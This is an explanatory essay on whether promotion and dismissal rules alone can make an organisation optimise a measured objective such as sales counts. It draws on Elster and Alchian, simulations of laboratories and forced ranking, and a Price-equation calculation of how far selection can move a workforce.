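# Can promotion and firing rules alone make an organisation optimise its measured objective, and how strong must the pressure be?

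## What is the claim, and what does "selection alone" mean?

Selection within an organisation is the change in its membership that comes from hiring, promotion and dismissal. When these decisions depend on a number, such as sales, test scores or publications, people who do well on it tend to stay and rise, while those who do badly tend to leave. After some years, the whole organisation may do well on it too. Economists and social theorists have long disagreed about how much this filtering can explain. More recently, people who write about AI companies have asked whether it could make an organisation pursue something that none of its members intends.

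A hypothetical firm has 1,000 salespeople. Once a year it counts the contracts each of them signed, fires the 100 with the lowest counts, hires 100 replacements, and promotes a few of the highest scorers to run teams and, later, to set policy. This is a simplified version of what some real firms have done. In the 1980s, General Electric rated a tenth of its staff as poor performers each year and fired them. Steve Scullen, a management researcher at Drake University, said in a press release on Newswise that a significant number of organisations used "rank and yank" systems or were considering them.

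The firm's measured objective is the count of contracts, which it uses to judge its members. The intended goal is what the owners presumably wanted the count to stand for, such as profitable business with customers who come back. A salesperson who hides a product's faults signs the contract but loses the customer. Gaming means raising the measured objective in ways that do not serve the intended goal, whether or not the person does it on purpose. In *Promotions and Subjective Performance Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on how firms reward staff, Masschelein calls a measure that can be raised this way incongruent, and gives rank as an example, since employees competing for one promotion can move up by sabotaging a colleague.

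### Three ways the rule can raise the count

In *Reinforcement and selection*, the social theorist Elster (2015) notes that causes come before their effects, so nobody can explain a single action by what it led to. Consequences can help explain a recurring pattern, though, because the results of what someone did on Monday can be among the causes of their doing it again on Tuesday. Elster names two ways this happens, reinforcement and selection. He then divides reinforcement according to whether the person notices the reward and decides to seek it again, or simply drifts towards it. The online essay *Unconscious Economics* applies the resulting three channels to salespeople on commission.

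The familiar channel is an incentive effect, a change in the firm's average that occurs when people consciously change their behaviour to gain a reward or avoid dismissal. For example, a salesperson who knows the rule makes more calls in December, or keeps quiet about a product's drawbacks, to keep the job. Elster remarks in *Explaining Social Behavior* that when managers pay staff for reaching a target, the expected reward is enough to explain what the staff do.

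Reinforcement works without the calculation. Infants whose parents pick them up when they cry learn to cry more, and Elster sees no reason to think that they first notice the benefit and then cry at will. A salesperson can drift in the same way. If the pushier of the pitches she is comfortable with bring her more praise and money, she may use them more often a year later without having decided to. This drift does not reliably lead to the most rewarding behaviour. Elster describes animals that can press two levers, one that gives a reward after a varying number of presses and one that gives a reward after a varying time. They would collect the most by pressing the first lever nearly always and checking the second now and then, but they press the second far more often than that.

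Selection can change a group's average without changing any individual. In an example of Elster's, 10 animals out of 100 forage so well that they leave ten surviving offspring each, while the other 90 leave five each. If the young forage as their parents did, efficient foragers rise from 10% of the population to about 18% of the next generation (100 of 550), though no individual has learned anything. In the sales firm, people who are naturally a little more ruthless sign more contracts, so fewer of them are among the 100 who go each year. A selection effect is a change in the average that comes from who the firm hires, keeps, promotes or dismisses, while each person's behaviour stays the same.

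This last channel is appealing because it assumes so little about people. Many who hear an economist's account of incentives object that they would not behave that way, and would not know how to maximise a sales figure if they tried. *Unconscious Economics* accepts that an honest salesperson may well remain honest under the rule, but argues that the firm changes anyway because the rule affects which salespeople stay. The essay also suggests that selection is "probably" more important than conscious motivation, but it offers only illustrations and no data, so this suggestion is best read as a hypothesis.

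### Why "alone" matters

A firing rule filters people, but it also frightens them. Suppose the average rises from 100 contracts per person to 110 in the year after the firm introduces its rule. Better people may have replaced worse ones, or everyone may have worked harder after seeing 100 colleagues fired. The rise alone does not show that selection caused any of it.

Economists who study personnel decisions treat separating selection from incentives as a standing problem. Frederiksen builds a model in which layoffs have a "dual role", creating incentives for employees and also sorting them, and uses it to explain why a firm might want layoffs on top of promotions and bonuses, which are cheaper ways to motivate. Kwon (2005), in *Threat of Dismissal*, notes how hard it is to tell whether a firm fires poor performers because they do not suit the job or because it wants the others to make an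 effort, and proposes a statistical method for separating the two. In Masschelein, promotions also serve both purposes, because they let a firm use what it has learned about employees' ability and give people a prize to work for.

One laboratory experiment shows how much the fear of being fired can raise output. In *Firing threats*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti (2015) gave some bosses in a virtual workplace the power to fire up to a third of their workers. Those organisations produced twice as much as organisations in which nobody could be fired. They report that when they removed the threat, production dropped and workers went back to amusing themselves on the job. A gain from having better workers would have lasted as long as those workers stayed, so the part that disappeared with the threat must have come from changed behaviour. The experiment is weak evidence about how much selection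 could achieve over ten years in a real firm, but it is a good reason not to credit selection with a jump in output that follows a new firing rule.

The opposite confusion also occurs, because schemes that look like pure incentives can change who works in an organisation. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose 44% when the Safelite Glass Corporation moved to piece rates, and his theory predicted that the new pay would attract abler workers as well as raise average productivity. Lazear (2003), in *Output-Based Pay*, describes selection as an explanation of such pay that had not received much attention. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* found that the threat of dismissal in Washington's public schools raised voluntary departures among low-performing teachers by 11 percentage points. This case is borderline because resigning is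 a conscious response to a threat, but the resignations affect a school's average by changing who teaches there, which is a selection effect.

To isolate selection, the thought experiment has to hold each person's way of selling fixed and let only the list of staff change. Keeping the firm's rule secret would stop people from responding to it, but they would still drift towards pushier pitches because customers and colleagues would go on rewarding those pitches.

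Arguments about real organisations seldom isolate selection from other mechanisms. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay from October 2025, argues that an AI company could accept a risk of catastrophe that almost every employee would reject, without any deliberate effort by individuals inside it. One of its mechanisms is selection in the strict sense. If people's estimates of the danger scatter at random around the truth, and the company hires those whose estimates are low, its staff will sincerely believe the risky course is acceptable. Another mechanism depends on calculation, because employees who expect the company to replace any dissenter with someone compliant see no point in dissenting. The essay presents its list as an existence proof and leaves open which mechanisms matter and what their combined effect is. It gives reasons to think that an organisation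 can act against its members' wishes, which is a broader claim than that selection alone can make it do so.

### What the filter works on

A salesperson's count for one year depends on both a lasting trait and temporary circumstances. The lasting trait is the part of performance that carries over from one year to the next, such as skill, stamina and a willingness to press a hesitant customer. The temporary circumstances might be a good territory or a large client who happened to be buying. The firm dismisses people based on the total count, but only the lasting trait carries over in those it keeps. A small worked example shows how much this matters.

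Suppose the average is 100 contracts, and the firm fires the 100 people with the lowest counts, who averaged 60. It replaces them with ordinary recruits who would average 100. Suppose also that there are no promotions and nobody changes how they sell. If the counts reflected only lasting differences, the average next year is 104. If half of the shortfall was bad luck, the people fired would have averaged 80 had they stayed, so the average rises only to 102. If the shortfall was all bad luck, the average stays at 100.

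The accuracy of the score, written *r*, is the correlation between one year's score and the lasting trait. Its square is the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. In the middle case above, the reliability is 0.5 and the accuracy about 0.71. Ranking people against each other helps somewhat because, as Masschelein points out, a shock such as a recession affects everyone and doesn't change their order, but ranking doesn't correct for luck that affects only one person.

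Salespeople must also differ in the lasting trait. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of that trait among them, and if it is zero, the firm has nothing to filter. The yearly gain depends on the spread, the accuracy and the share of people the firm replaces.

Whether gains build up also depends on unrelated turnover and inheritance. Unrelated turnover means departures that have nothing to do with the score, such as when people retire, follow a partner to another city, or go back to university. These departures take strong and weak sellers alike, and if the replacements come from the same outside pool as before, they pull the average back towards that pool. A firm that loses 150 people a year this way replaces more of its staff through unrelated turnover than through its rule. Inheritance is the passing of traits or practices from successful members to newcomers. It happens automatically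 among Elster's foragers, since the young take after their parents, but a sales firm has to rely on hiring, training or imitation, which may not pass on much.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that selection makes an organisation optimise a number can mean quite different things, and people often treat evidence for the weakest version as evidence for the strongest.

The rising-average claim is that the firm's average count, or at least its average lasting trait, goes up. This is a claim about who works there, and it implies nothing about what the firm will do when it next has to choose a product or answer a complaint.

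The as-if claim is that the firm behaves as though it wanted only contracts. An outsider who assumed this would predict its decisions well, including whom it recruits and which complaints it ignores, even if no one inside it thinks in those terms. Elster doubts that selection produces such behaviour. He says that even if competition weeds out inefficient firms, there remains a "vast step" from better efficiency to the as-if maximisation that economists assume. Similarly, he argues that elections remove politicians who cannot win, but this does not show that the survivors care only about winning. Likewise, those who survive in the sales firm must be able to sell, but they may also care about other things.

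Promotion could narrow the gap. *Unconscious Economics* argues that salespeople who are promoted will later choose the firm's policies, and will tend to favour policies that suit people like themselves while honestly believing those policies are the most reasonable. A small bias in who gets promoted could then greatly change what the firm does. This is plausible, but the essay does not test it, and it works only if the trait that helps people sell contracts also shapes their judgement about policy.

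The search claim, the boldest, is that the firm finds ways of raising the count that nobody there had used, and finds more when the old ones fail. Firing alone cannot do this, because it removes bad pitches without creating good ones, so something else has to supply variety. Elster recounts how the Norwegian minister and sociologist Eilert Sundt explained in the 1860s why boats improved. No builder could make two boats exactly alike, seamen noticed which ones handled better, and builders copied those. The boats got better without a plan, until any further small change made them worse. Sundt also saw that builders might begin to experiment on purpose, and the process then involves foresight as well as selection.

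*Optimisation*, an essay of May 2026, generalises this difference. Something may be good at producing an outcome because it follows predictions about how to produce it, or because past selection shaped it to do so, and in the second case it tends to cope badly with unfamiliar conditions. For example, if a regulator banned doorstep selling, a firm that searches would work out another approach, while a firm that had only accumulated gifted doorstep sellers would be left with 1,000 people whose skill it could no longer legally use.

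The distinction blurs in practice, as the essay acknowledges, especially when selection acts on people, who can plan. A yearly cull might favour inventive salespeople, who would then search for better methods themselves. Whether that counts as selection alone depends on why they invent. It does if they would tinker with their methods under any rule, since selection then explains why the firm is full of tinkerers. It doesn't if they tinker because they are afraid of landing in the bottom 100, since the cull is then also acting as an incentive.

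The three claims need different amounts of selection. A single round of dismissals based on a fairly accurate score can raise the average. For the firm to behave as if it wanted contracts, the filtering must last longer, outpace unrelated turnover and reach the people who set policy. Search also needs a steady supply of new practices and a way to pass on the ones that work.

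## Can selection serve a goal that no member intends?

Economists first argued about this in connection with markets. Their textbooks described firms that maximise profit, and critics objected that no manager knows enough to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) accepted the objection but kept most of the textbook's tools. He argued that nobody can follow the instruction to maximise profit when the future is uncertain, because one plan may have a higher average return and another a narrower range of outcomes, and it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. But only firms that make a profit survive, whatever reasoning their managers used.

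He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only people still moving are on that road. They were lucky, but an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the surviving traffic would be there instead, without any traveller having changed course. *Unconscious Economics* gives the modern example of a video site that pays by the view. Creators whose titles were always a little lurid gain money and influence, so different creators succeed even if none of them changes style.

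Another of Alchian's examples is closer to a personnel rule, though the selection is among firms rather than employees. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. They may all be telling the truth. Firms that use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Alchian concluded that motive and foresight are sufficient for such an outcome but not necessary, and added that he did not think them absent from real business.

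### From survival to maximisation

Three years later Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, contrasts the two positions. For Friedman, a firm's behaviour could come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". He argued that firms that happen to act like well-informed profit maximisers prosper and expand while the others lose resources, so economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian claimed only that survivors do better than their actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs.

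Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions selection would produce the behaviour of profit-maximising firms. Survival alone does not guarantee that behaviour, as Friedman's case of "random chance" shows. A firm that sets its prices by lot and hits on the best price this year will earn money to expand. But it draws lots again next year, so the expansion has only given a larger share of the market to a firm with no better policy than before. Selection can favour a way of behaving only if some firm has tried it and the behaviour lasts. Selection also does little if the owners of profitable firms take the money out instead of reinvesting it.

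*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition among organisations takes very long to settle, and weaker strategies often survive because they gained a foothold early. At any given time, an industry may therefore contain many firms that are far from the best policy.

In the sales firm with 1,000 staff that fires the 100 lowest scorers each year, an employee can survive without maximising. The people ranked fifth and 850th both keep their jobs. The firing rule removes weak sellers, but in any one year it does not favour excellent sellers over adequate ones. Promotion does, because the firm promotes only the highest scorers. A claim that the firm will come to maximise contracts therefore depends mostly on its promotions.

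### The feedback behind a practice

Functional explanations have a poor reputation in social theory because they are easy to invent. Someone notices that a practice benefits an organisation and concludes that the practice exists because of that benefit. Elster requires such an explanation to identify the feedback, meaning the chain of causes through which the benefit keeps the practice in place, because without that chain the benefit may be an accident.

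Pressing hesitant customers raises a salesperson's sales count, and under a promotion and firing rule the organisation uses that count to choose whom to keep and promote. This causal chain doesn't require anyone, including the manager who fires people, to know that pressing customers raised the counts.

This loop explains why pressing is common, but not why the firm counts contracts. Somebody chose that measure on purpose, whereas nobody placed the petrol stations in Alchian's example to sort the travellers. The sales firm's owners meant to filter their staff, and presumably meant the filter to bring them good business, but nobody had to intend that it would favour pressing.

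### Laboratories that spread by publishing

A computer simulation shows that such a loop can run without people's motives driving it. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a community of 100 laboratories in which success depends on publications, the measured objective. The intended goal is presumably true findings. The model assumes that nobody cheats or changes methods to get ahead, which rules out incentive effects and reinforcement.

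Each lab has an effort level, *e*, between 1 and 100, which represents how carefully it avoids errors, and a power, *W*, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. All labs begin with effort 75 and power 0.8, and one in ten new hypotheses is true. The false-positive rate, the chance that a lab finds support for a false hypothesis, is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). Effort also takes time, so the chance that a lab starts a study in a given time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

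Selection happens after each round of research. The program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and lets the one with the highest accumulated pay-off found a new lab, much as a successful professor's student might. The new lab copies its parent's methods, but there is a 1% chance that its effort differs from the parent's by a small random amount, equally likely to be an increase or a decrease.

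In the central run, Smaldino and McElreath held power constant, left out replication and let effort evolve. Effort fell and false findings multiplied. The two equations give the position of a typical lab at the starting effort and at the lowest possible effort:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per time step | 0.625 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Publications per time step | 0.078 | 0.68 |
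| True findings among them | 0.050 | 0.08 |
| False findings among them | 0.028 | 0.60 |
| False share of publications | 36% | 88% |

A lab at the lowest effort publishes nearly nine times as much as one at the starting effort, so an appointments committee that counts papers would favour it. It publishes somewhat more true findings, because it runs more studies, but also about 21 times as many false ones, and readers have no easy way to tell them apart. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The increase in true findings is probably overstated, because in the model a lab can cut its effort without losing any power to detect real effects.

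The average rises, and the community also reaches a level of carelessness that no founding lab had. All 100 labs start out identical, so at first selection has nothing to filter. Copying errors then create small differences, which accumulate because each new lab starts from its parent's level. This shows that selection can search, but only in a modest sense, since it adjusts a single parameter that the modellers provided. In another run, they held effort constant and let power evolve, and the labs ended up declaring every hypothesis true.

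The search is also easy when only one trait varies, since every small step towards carelessness is rewarded. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it might have to climb down first. An organisation would face the same problem if better methods required a temporary loss of output.

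### Why checking did not stop the decline

Replication, in which labs repeat published studies, did not keep effort from collapsing when Smaldino and McElreath tested it under favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, and a lab whose original finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the publication had earned. The share of studies that labs devoted to replication rose from 1% to about 8%. Even fixing that share at half of all studies only slowed the decline in effort.

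To find out why, they built a simpler version without evolution. Half the labs were careful, with a false-positive rate of 5%, and half were careless, with a rate of 20%. As replication became more common, careful labs could do better on average. But the highest scorers were still careless labs that nobody had caught, and in the full model the highest scorers start the new labs. Similarly, in a firm that promotes only its top few, a risky habit could spread through promotion even if it harms most of the people who have it.

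Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, tried other remedies in a related model. Each study used up research money, and labs had to win grants to continue. Careless work no longer saved any time, but it still produced more positive results, and the decline still occurred. Giving out grants by lottery slowed the decline but did not change where it ended. New labs still inherited their methods from the most published ones, and a lottery cannot offset selection at another stage because it favours no type of lab.

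A lottery with an entry requirement did much better than a pure lottery. When the funder excluded only labs with false-positive rates of 30% or more, the share of false findings in the literature was in many cases 60% lower. However, the model's funder knows every lab's false-positive rate, and Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that rigour is notoriously hard to judge in practice.

Under stricter peer review, very good but imperfect reviewers kept many errors out of the journals, while the labs stayed as careless as before. The equivalent for the sales firm would be a compliance office that cancels bad contracts after they are signed. Customers would be better off, but the firm would go on promoting the same people unless the cancellations also lowered a salesperson's count.

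### How much the laboratories can prove

These models show that the argument is coherent, but not how quickly anything would happen in a real organisation. Smaldino and McElreath ran theirs for a million steps, replacing one lab in a hundred at each step, or 10,000 complete turnovers of the community. Most runs of the 2019 model settled after about 100,000 steps, or 1,000 turnovers. A real workforce could shift much faster at first because it already contains plenty of variety. But the lack of inheritance could slow it down, since new labs in the model copy their parents almost perfectly and new salespeople have no parent to copy.

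The evidence from actual science is suggestive at best. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24%, and it had not improved despite decades of complaints. This is consistent with a system that does not reward careful methods, but equally consistent with researchers deliberately cutting corners to keep their jobs. The two researchers themselves say the evidence cannot settle how much of each is happening. The reviews also show no decline in power over the period.

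The hiring filter itself is easier to document. Brischoux and Angelier counted the publications of evolutionary biologists hired by the French research organisation CNRS. The average number at hiring rose from 12.5 in 2005 to 22 in 2013. The count does not measure whether the biologists' methods got worse.

### Who applies and who leaves

Selection doesn't depend only on an organisation's formal decisions, because people also sort themselves. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition: people apply to organisations that appeal to them, the organisation chooses among the applicants, and those who fit badly tend to leave. If the sales firm gets a reputation for pushiness, people who dislike pushing customers will look for work elsewhere, so the firm never has to reject them and has no record of them in its personnel files.

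The October 2025 essay on irresponsible AI companies relies partly on this sort of filtering. It argues that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company with purely financial interests, so such a company might accept some risk of ending the world to avoid bankruptcy. Its employees would presumably object. The essay suggests that, besides hiring people who think the danger is small, a company could end up with staff who are shy about speaking up or whose circumstances make them compliant. It could also isolate a safety team and leave it short of resources until its members quit. Because companies compete, the essay adds, successful ones are likely to end up with habits that raise profits.

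A commenter who identified as an OpenAI employee confirmed some of this and disputed the rest. The commenter said that hiring was selective, but largely because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that those who join and care a great deal often leave because of stress or because they feel sidelined. The commenter knew of only one person whom the company had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and called the circumstances complicated. If this is right, selection happens mainly because people don't apply or they resign, and dismissal plays almost no part.

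Another commenter took the same facts to mean that the company had actively filtered out people with strong views on safety. The staff would end up much the same either way, but the remedy would differ, since protection against unfair dismissal would not help people who leave because they are unhappy.

The replies also offered explanations that don't require a filter. The OpenAI commenter thought that most people anywhere lack strong beliefs about where their work is heading, and that a company that roughly doubles in size every year inevitably takes on the cultures of its recruits' former employers. Someone else suggested that many employees knowingly accept the risk because they expect their own company to use its power better than whichever competitor would replace it. These remarks from an online discussion show which explanations people close to the subject find plausible, but not how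 common each one is.

### Making the argument testable

The same discussion brought out the main weakness of selection arguments, which is that if a study finds no sign of selection, their defenders can always reply that the real mechanism is more indirect. One participant noted that a preference for certain beliefs could influence judgements about "culture fit" without appearing in any hiring policy, but urged caution about this kind of explanation. The participant compared it to research on discrimination, where a company can treat women unfairly without any written rule, but an investigator who keeps postulating one more hidden layer will find guilt everywhere.

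A selection explanation can be tested if it specifies, before anyone looks at the data, the trait, the point at which the filter acts and the direction of the effect. For example, an AI company could ask everyone it offers a job how dangerous they think the technology is, and repeat the question each year. If selection is at work, people who decline or later resign should have given higher initial estimates than those who stay. If the estimates of those who stay fall after they join, selection cannot explain that change. If leavers and stayers began with the same estimates, the claim about resignations is wrong. The filter might instead act earlier, on who applies, but that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

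Such a study has to include the people who left. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel to show how misleading survivors can be. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. Likewise, a sales firm where a few veterans have topped the list for years cannot conclude that its rule selected good salespeople until it knows how many people started.

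## How far does selection move a workforce, and where does it stop?

Biologists use an equation named after George Price to calculate what a filter does to an average, and it works for salespeople as well as for animals. In its simplest form it is:

change in the average trait = covariance(relative success, trait)

Relative success is an individual's number of successors divided by the average number. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and zero when the two are unrelated. For Elster's foragers, the trait can be 1 for an efficient forager and 0 for any other, so the average trait value is the efficient share of the population. The covariance is 0.082, which is the rise in that share from 10% to about 18%.

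This form of the equation assumes that the young resemble their parents. Otherwise it needs a correction term, which is the average difference between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its relative success. Suppose only half the young of efficient foragers pick up the skill, and no other young do. The correction is then −0.091, which slightly outweighs the gain from selection, so the efficient share falls to 9% even though efficient foragers still leave twice as many young as the rest.

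In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) stresses that the equation depends on relative success. A gene that saved its whole species from extinction would not spread, because it would help rival genes just as much. He also points out that covariance, unlike correlation, depends on the size of the differences. If the sales firm made everyone read from the same script, its ranking could still be accurate, but the best and worst sellers would be only a few contracts apart, so firing the worst would achieve little.

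### What one year of firing gains

An employee whom the firm keeps is, in effect, his own successor, with nothing lost in inheritance, while one it fires has no successor. Recruits have no parents inside the firm, so they have to be added to the calculation separately.

Suppose scores and lasting traits both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The firm fires the lowest-scoring fraction *f* of its staff, those below a cut-off score *c*, measured in standard deviations from the average. Their average score is −φ(*c*)/*f*, where φ(*c*) is the normal density, the height of the bell curve at *c*. For the lowest 10%, *c* is −1.28, φ(*c*) is 0.175 and the average score is −1.75.

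Some of that shortfall is bad luck. Someone who scores *s* standard deviations from the average has, on average, a lasting trait that is only *r* × σ × *s* from the average. The people fired are therefore *r*σφ(*c*)/*f* below average in the trait that matters. If the firm replaces them from its original applicant pool, it gains that much at a fraction *f* of its desks, and *f* cancels out:

gain in the first year = *r* × σ × φ(*c*)

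With an accuracy of 0.7, firing 10% of the staff gains about 0.12σ and firing 1% gains about 0.02σ. Firing ten times as many people yields less than seven times the gain because the additional people fired rank higher and are less weak. The gain peaks at 0.28σ, when the firm fires half its staff. Firing 90% would gain no more than firing 10%, because average recruits would then fill nine out of ten jobs.

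σ is the spread among people who do this job, and they may be fairly alike before the firm ranks anyone. *Naturally occurring selection* examined mental ability test scores in real applicant pools and found more similarity within those pools than earlier research had.

 A firm that borrowed σ from the general working population would therefore expect too much from its rule.

### Where the gains stop

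In the second year the firm starts from a higher average, but its recruits still come from the same pool. Gains end when the people it fires are, on average, as good as the people it hires.

In the sales firm, when luck accounts for half of the shortfall, the lowest 100 sellers normally sign 20 contracts fewer than the average. If the average reached 120, the lowest 100 sellers would normally sign 100 contracts each, the same as recruits, so replacing them would not change the average.

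Turnover unrelated to scores makes the gains stop sooner. Suppose another 100 people leave this way each year. When the average is 110, their replacements average 10 fewer contracts than they did, which lowers the firm's average by one contract per head each year. The firing rule still raises it by one, so the average stays at 110.

If a fraction *u* leaves for unrelated reasons, the ceiling is *r*σφ(*c*)/(*f* + *u*) above the average recruit. The table gives the results for an accuracy of 0.7.

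| Share fired each year | Gain in first year | Ceiling with no other departures | Ceiling if another 10% leave | Years to get halfway if another 10% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02σ | 1.9σ | 0.17σ | 6 |
| 5% | 0.07σ | 1.4σ | 0.5σ | 4 |
| 10% | 0.12σ | 1.2σ | 0.6σ | 3 |
| 20% | 0.20σ | 1.0σ | 0.65σ | 2 |

The mildest rule, firing the lowest 1%, has the highest ceiling in theory, because those people are so weak that even a much better firm would gain by replacing them. But without other departures, the firm would take about 70 years to get halfway to that ceiling, and with other departures the rule achieves almost nothing. When other people are also leaving, doubling the share fired from 10% to 20% barely raises the ceiling, though the firm reaches it faster.

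These figures assume that the spread stays constant, but removing the lowest scorers makes the remaining staff more alike. After one round at 10%, the spread is about 6% narrower, and the score is slightly less accurate because the same amount of luck obscures smaller differences. Gains after the first year are therefore smaller than the formula gives, and the ceilings are only rough guides.

### What the simulations found

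In 2005, Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated 30 years of forced ranking in organisations. They varied the share of workers fired, the reliability of the ratings, the validity of the hiring method, the number of applicants per job and the rate of voluntary departures. According to Newswise, the average improvement was about 16% a year for the first two years, 2% in year six, 1% in year ten and zero after year twenty. The largest rise, 48%, occurred when organisations fired the most people and rated them reliably.

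The formula also predicts large early gains that fade. With 10% fired and another 10% leaving, each year's gain is four fifths of the one before, so the sixth year's gain is a third of the first year's. The simulated gains faded faster, partly because a narrower spread slows improvement and partly because a fixed gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

It is less clear what the percentages measure. The simulation tracked "performance potential", which corresponds to the lasting trait, and a percentage of a trait is meaningful only if the trait has a zero point. Mead and Sibbing (2012) extended the work in *Effects of Forced Distribution Rating Systems on Workforce Productivity and Potential* and stated their units, which makes the problem visible.

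The simulated firms each had 1,110 people (10 executives, 100 managers and 1,000 workers) and ran for ten years. Each applicant had a fixed potential, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. For each vacancy, the firm tested five applicants and hired the one with the highest score. Every year it rated its staff, with a reliability of 0.5 or 0.7, and fired the lowest-rated 5% or 10%. Low-rated employees were also more likely to quit.

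In firms that hired only from outside and fired 10% of staff a year, average potential rose from 0.38 standard deviations above the average applicant to 0.53 in the first year and 0.86 in the tenth. Mead and Sibbing describe the first-year rise as a 37% improvement. That percentage depends on the starting level, which was 0.38 only because the firm had hired whichever of five applicants seemed best. A firm that hired at random would have started at zero, so its percentage improvement would be undefined. Mead and Sibbing report larger gains than earlier simulations did, and suggest that firing the weakest people in the whole company, rather than in each workgroup, may be a reason. A lower starting level would also produce larger percentages.

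Their results, in standard deviations, are close to the formula's. The formula predicts first-year gains of 0.12 and 0.15 for the two reliabilities, and they found an average of 0.14. Their firms replaced about 24% of staff a year, including those who quit, which implies a ceiling of just under 0.6. By year ten the firms had gained 0.48 and were adding about 0.01 a year. The agreement is partly luck, because two effects in the simulation offset each other: weak employees quit more often, which increases the gain, and the spread narrows, which reduces it.

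Promotion from within made little difference to the average. Over ten years the gain was 0.48 when firms filled every vacancy from outside and 0.45 when they filled management posts only from their own staff. Mead and Sibbing assumed that potential as a worker carried over only partly to management, so the best workers were often not the best managers.

### Stopping the rule, and firing the wrong people

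The rule has to keep running to hold its gains, because unrelated turnover erodes them. Mulligan and Bull Schaefer (2011), in *A New Hope for Rank and Yank*, simulated organisations that fired the lowest 10% of each department for three years and then stopped. Potential rose quickly, then began falling back towards its starting level as soon as the firing ended. This surprised them, partly because consultants had recommended using the rule temporarily. By the formula, if another 10% leave each year for other reasons, three years of firing gain 0.3σ, and only about 0.1σ remains ten years after the rule ends.

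They also tried a gentler rule that warned people the first time they fell into the lowest 10% and fired them if it happened again. They concluded that this rule could capture some of the gains with fewer resignations, but they inferred the effect on resignations from earlier research on fairness and did not measure it in employees.

In *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, McEntire (2025) simulated 994 engineers in teams of seven, with each manager firing the team's weakest member. Managers judged talent perfectly, but 32% of the people fired were not among the company's least talented 15%, because some teams happened to be strong. When McEntire made the teams more uneven, as they might be if good managers attract good staff, the figure rose to 53%. Evans (2018) simulated the United States Army's appraisals in *Simulation-based analysis and optimization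 of the United States Army performance appraisal system* and found that cutting the average number of subordinates per rater from fifteen to five raised the number of misidentified personnel by about 60%.

In McEntire's own results, firing the weakest member of each team is more accurate than firing at random, although he concludes that the results are no better than random allocation. Even with uneven teams, 46% of the people fired were in the true lowest 15% of the company, compared with the 15% expected from random firing. Many of those fired wrongly were also below average. With perfect judgement, firing the lowest seventh of the whole company would gain 0.23σ in a year. Firing the weakest member of each team would gain 0.19σ if the teams were random and about 0.14σ if they were as uneven as McEntire's. The rule therefore keeps about 60% of the possible gain even with uneven teams, though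 it is unjust to many individuals.

His stronger objection, which he does not simulate, is that good engineers see capable colleagues fired and go elsewhere, which leaves the company with people who have fewer options. Under the formula, if the 10% who quit are on average half a σ better than their colleagues, the ceiling falls from 0.6σ to about 0.36σ. For the firm to get worse from the start, the people who quit would have to be as far above average as the people it fires are below. That is possible, but it would require top performers to leave in large numbers, and Mead and Sibbing assumed the opposite pattern of quitting. Neither simulation shows which pattern a real firm would face.

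### Raising the ceiling

A firm can raise the ceiling by hiring better people, since the ceiling is a fixed distance above the average recruit. In Mead and Sibbing's results, firms whose hiring test had a correlation of 0.5 with potential started at about 0.55, before they had fired anyone. Firms whose test had a correlation of 0.2 took about four years and several hundred dismissals to reach that level, firing a tenth of their staff each year on ratings with a reliability of 0.5.

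Attracting more applicants also helps, but with diminishing returns. The best of five people drawn at random is on average 1.2σ above the mean, the best of 50 about 2.2σ and the best of 500 about 3σ, and a firm that chooses with an imperfect test gets only part of that gain. The firing rule may also change who applies. McEntire cites research in which conscientious people saw forced ranking as a greater threat to their job security. If such people stay away, the firm hires from a worse pool, and selection can't raise the workforce as far.

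The other way to raise the ceiling is inheritance, where newcomers pick up a share *h* of the firm's advantage over the applicant pool through training or by watching colleagues. Each departure then lowers the firm's average by only 1 − *h* times as much as before, and the ceiling becomes *r*σφ(*c*)/((*f* + *u*)(1 − *h*)). With 10% fired and another 10% leaving, the ceiling doubles from 0.6σ to 1.2σ if newcomers learn half the advantage, and doubles again to about 2.5σ if they learn three quarters. If they learned all of it, the average could keep rising for as long as people still differed.

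Selection determines whom newcomers can learn from, but their learning is not itself a selection effect, because it changes how they sell rather than who is employed. They can also learn only what people can teach. A recruit can copy a colleague's way of closing a deal in a week but may never acquire her stamina.

### Can employees evolve?

Yudkowsky argues that competition for limited resources is not enough to keep evolution going. He lists seven conditions that together let selection build up complex adaptations, and argues that corporations fail them because a new company does not closely resemble the one it came from. Employees under a firing rule do not meet these conditions much better than corporations do.

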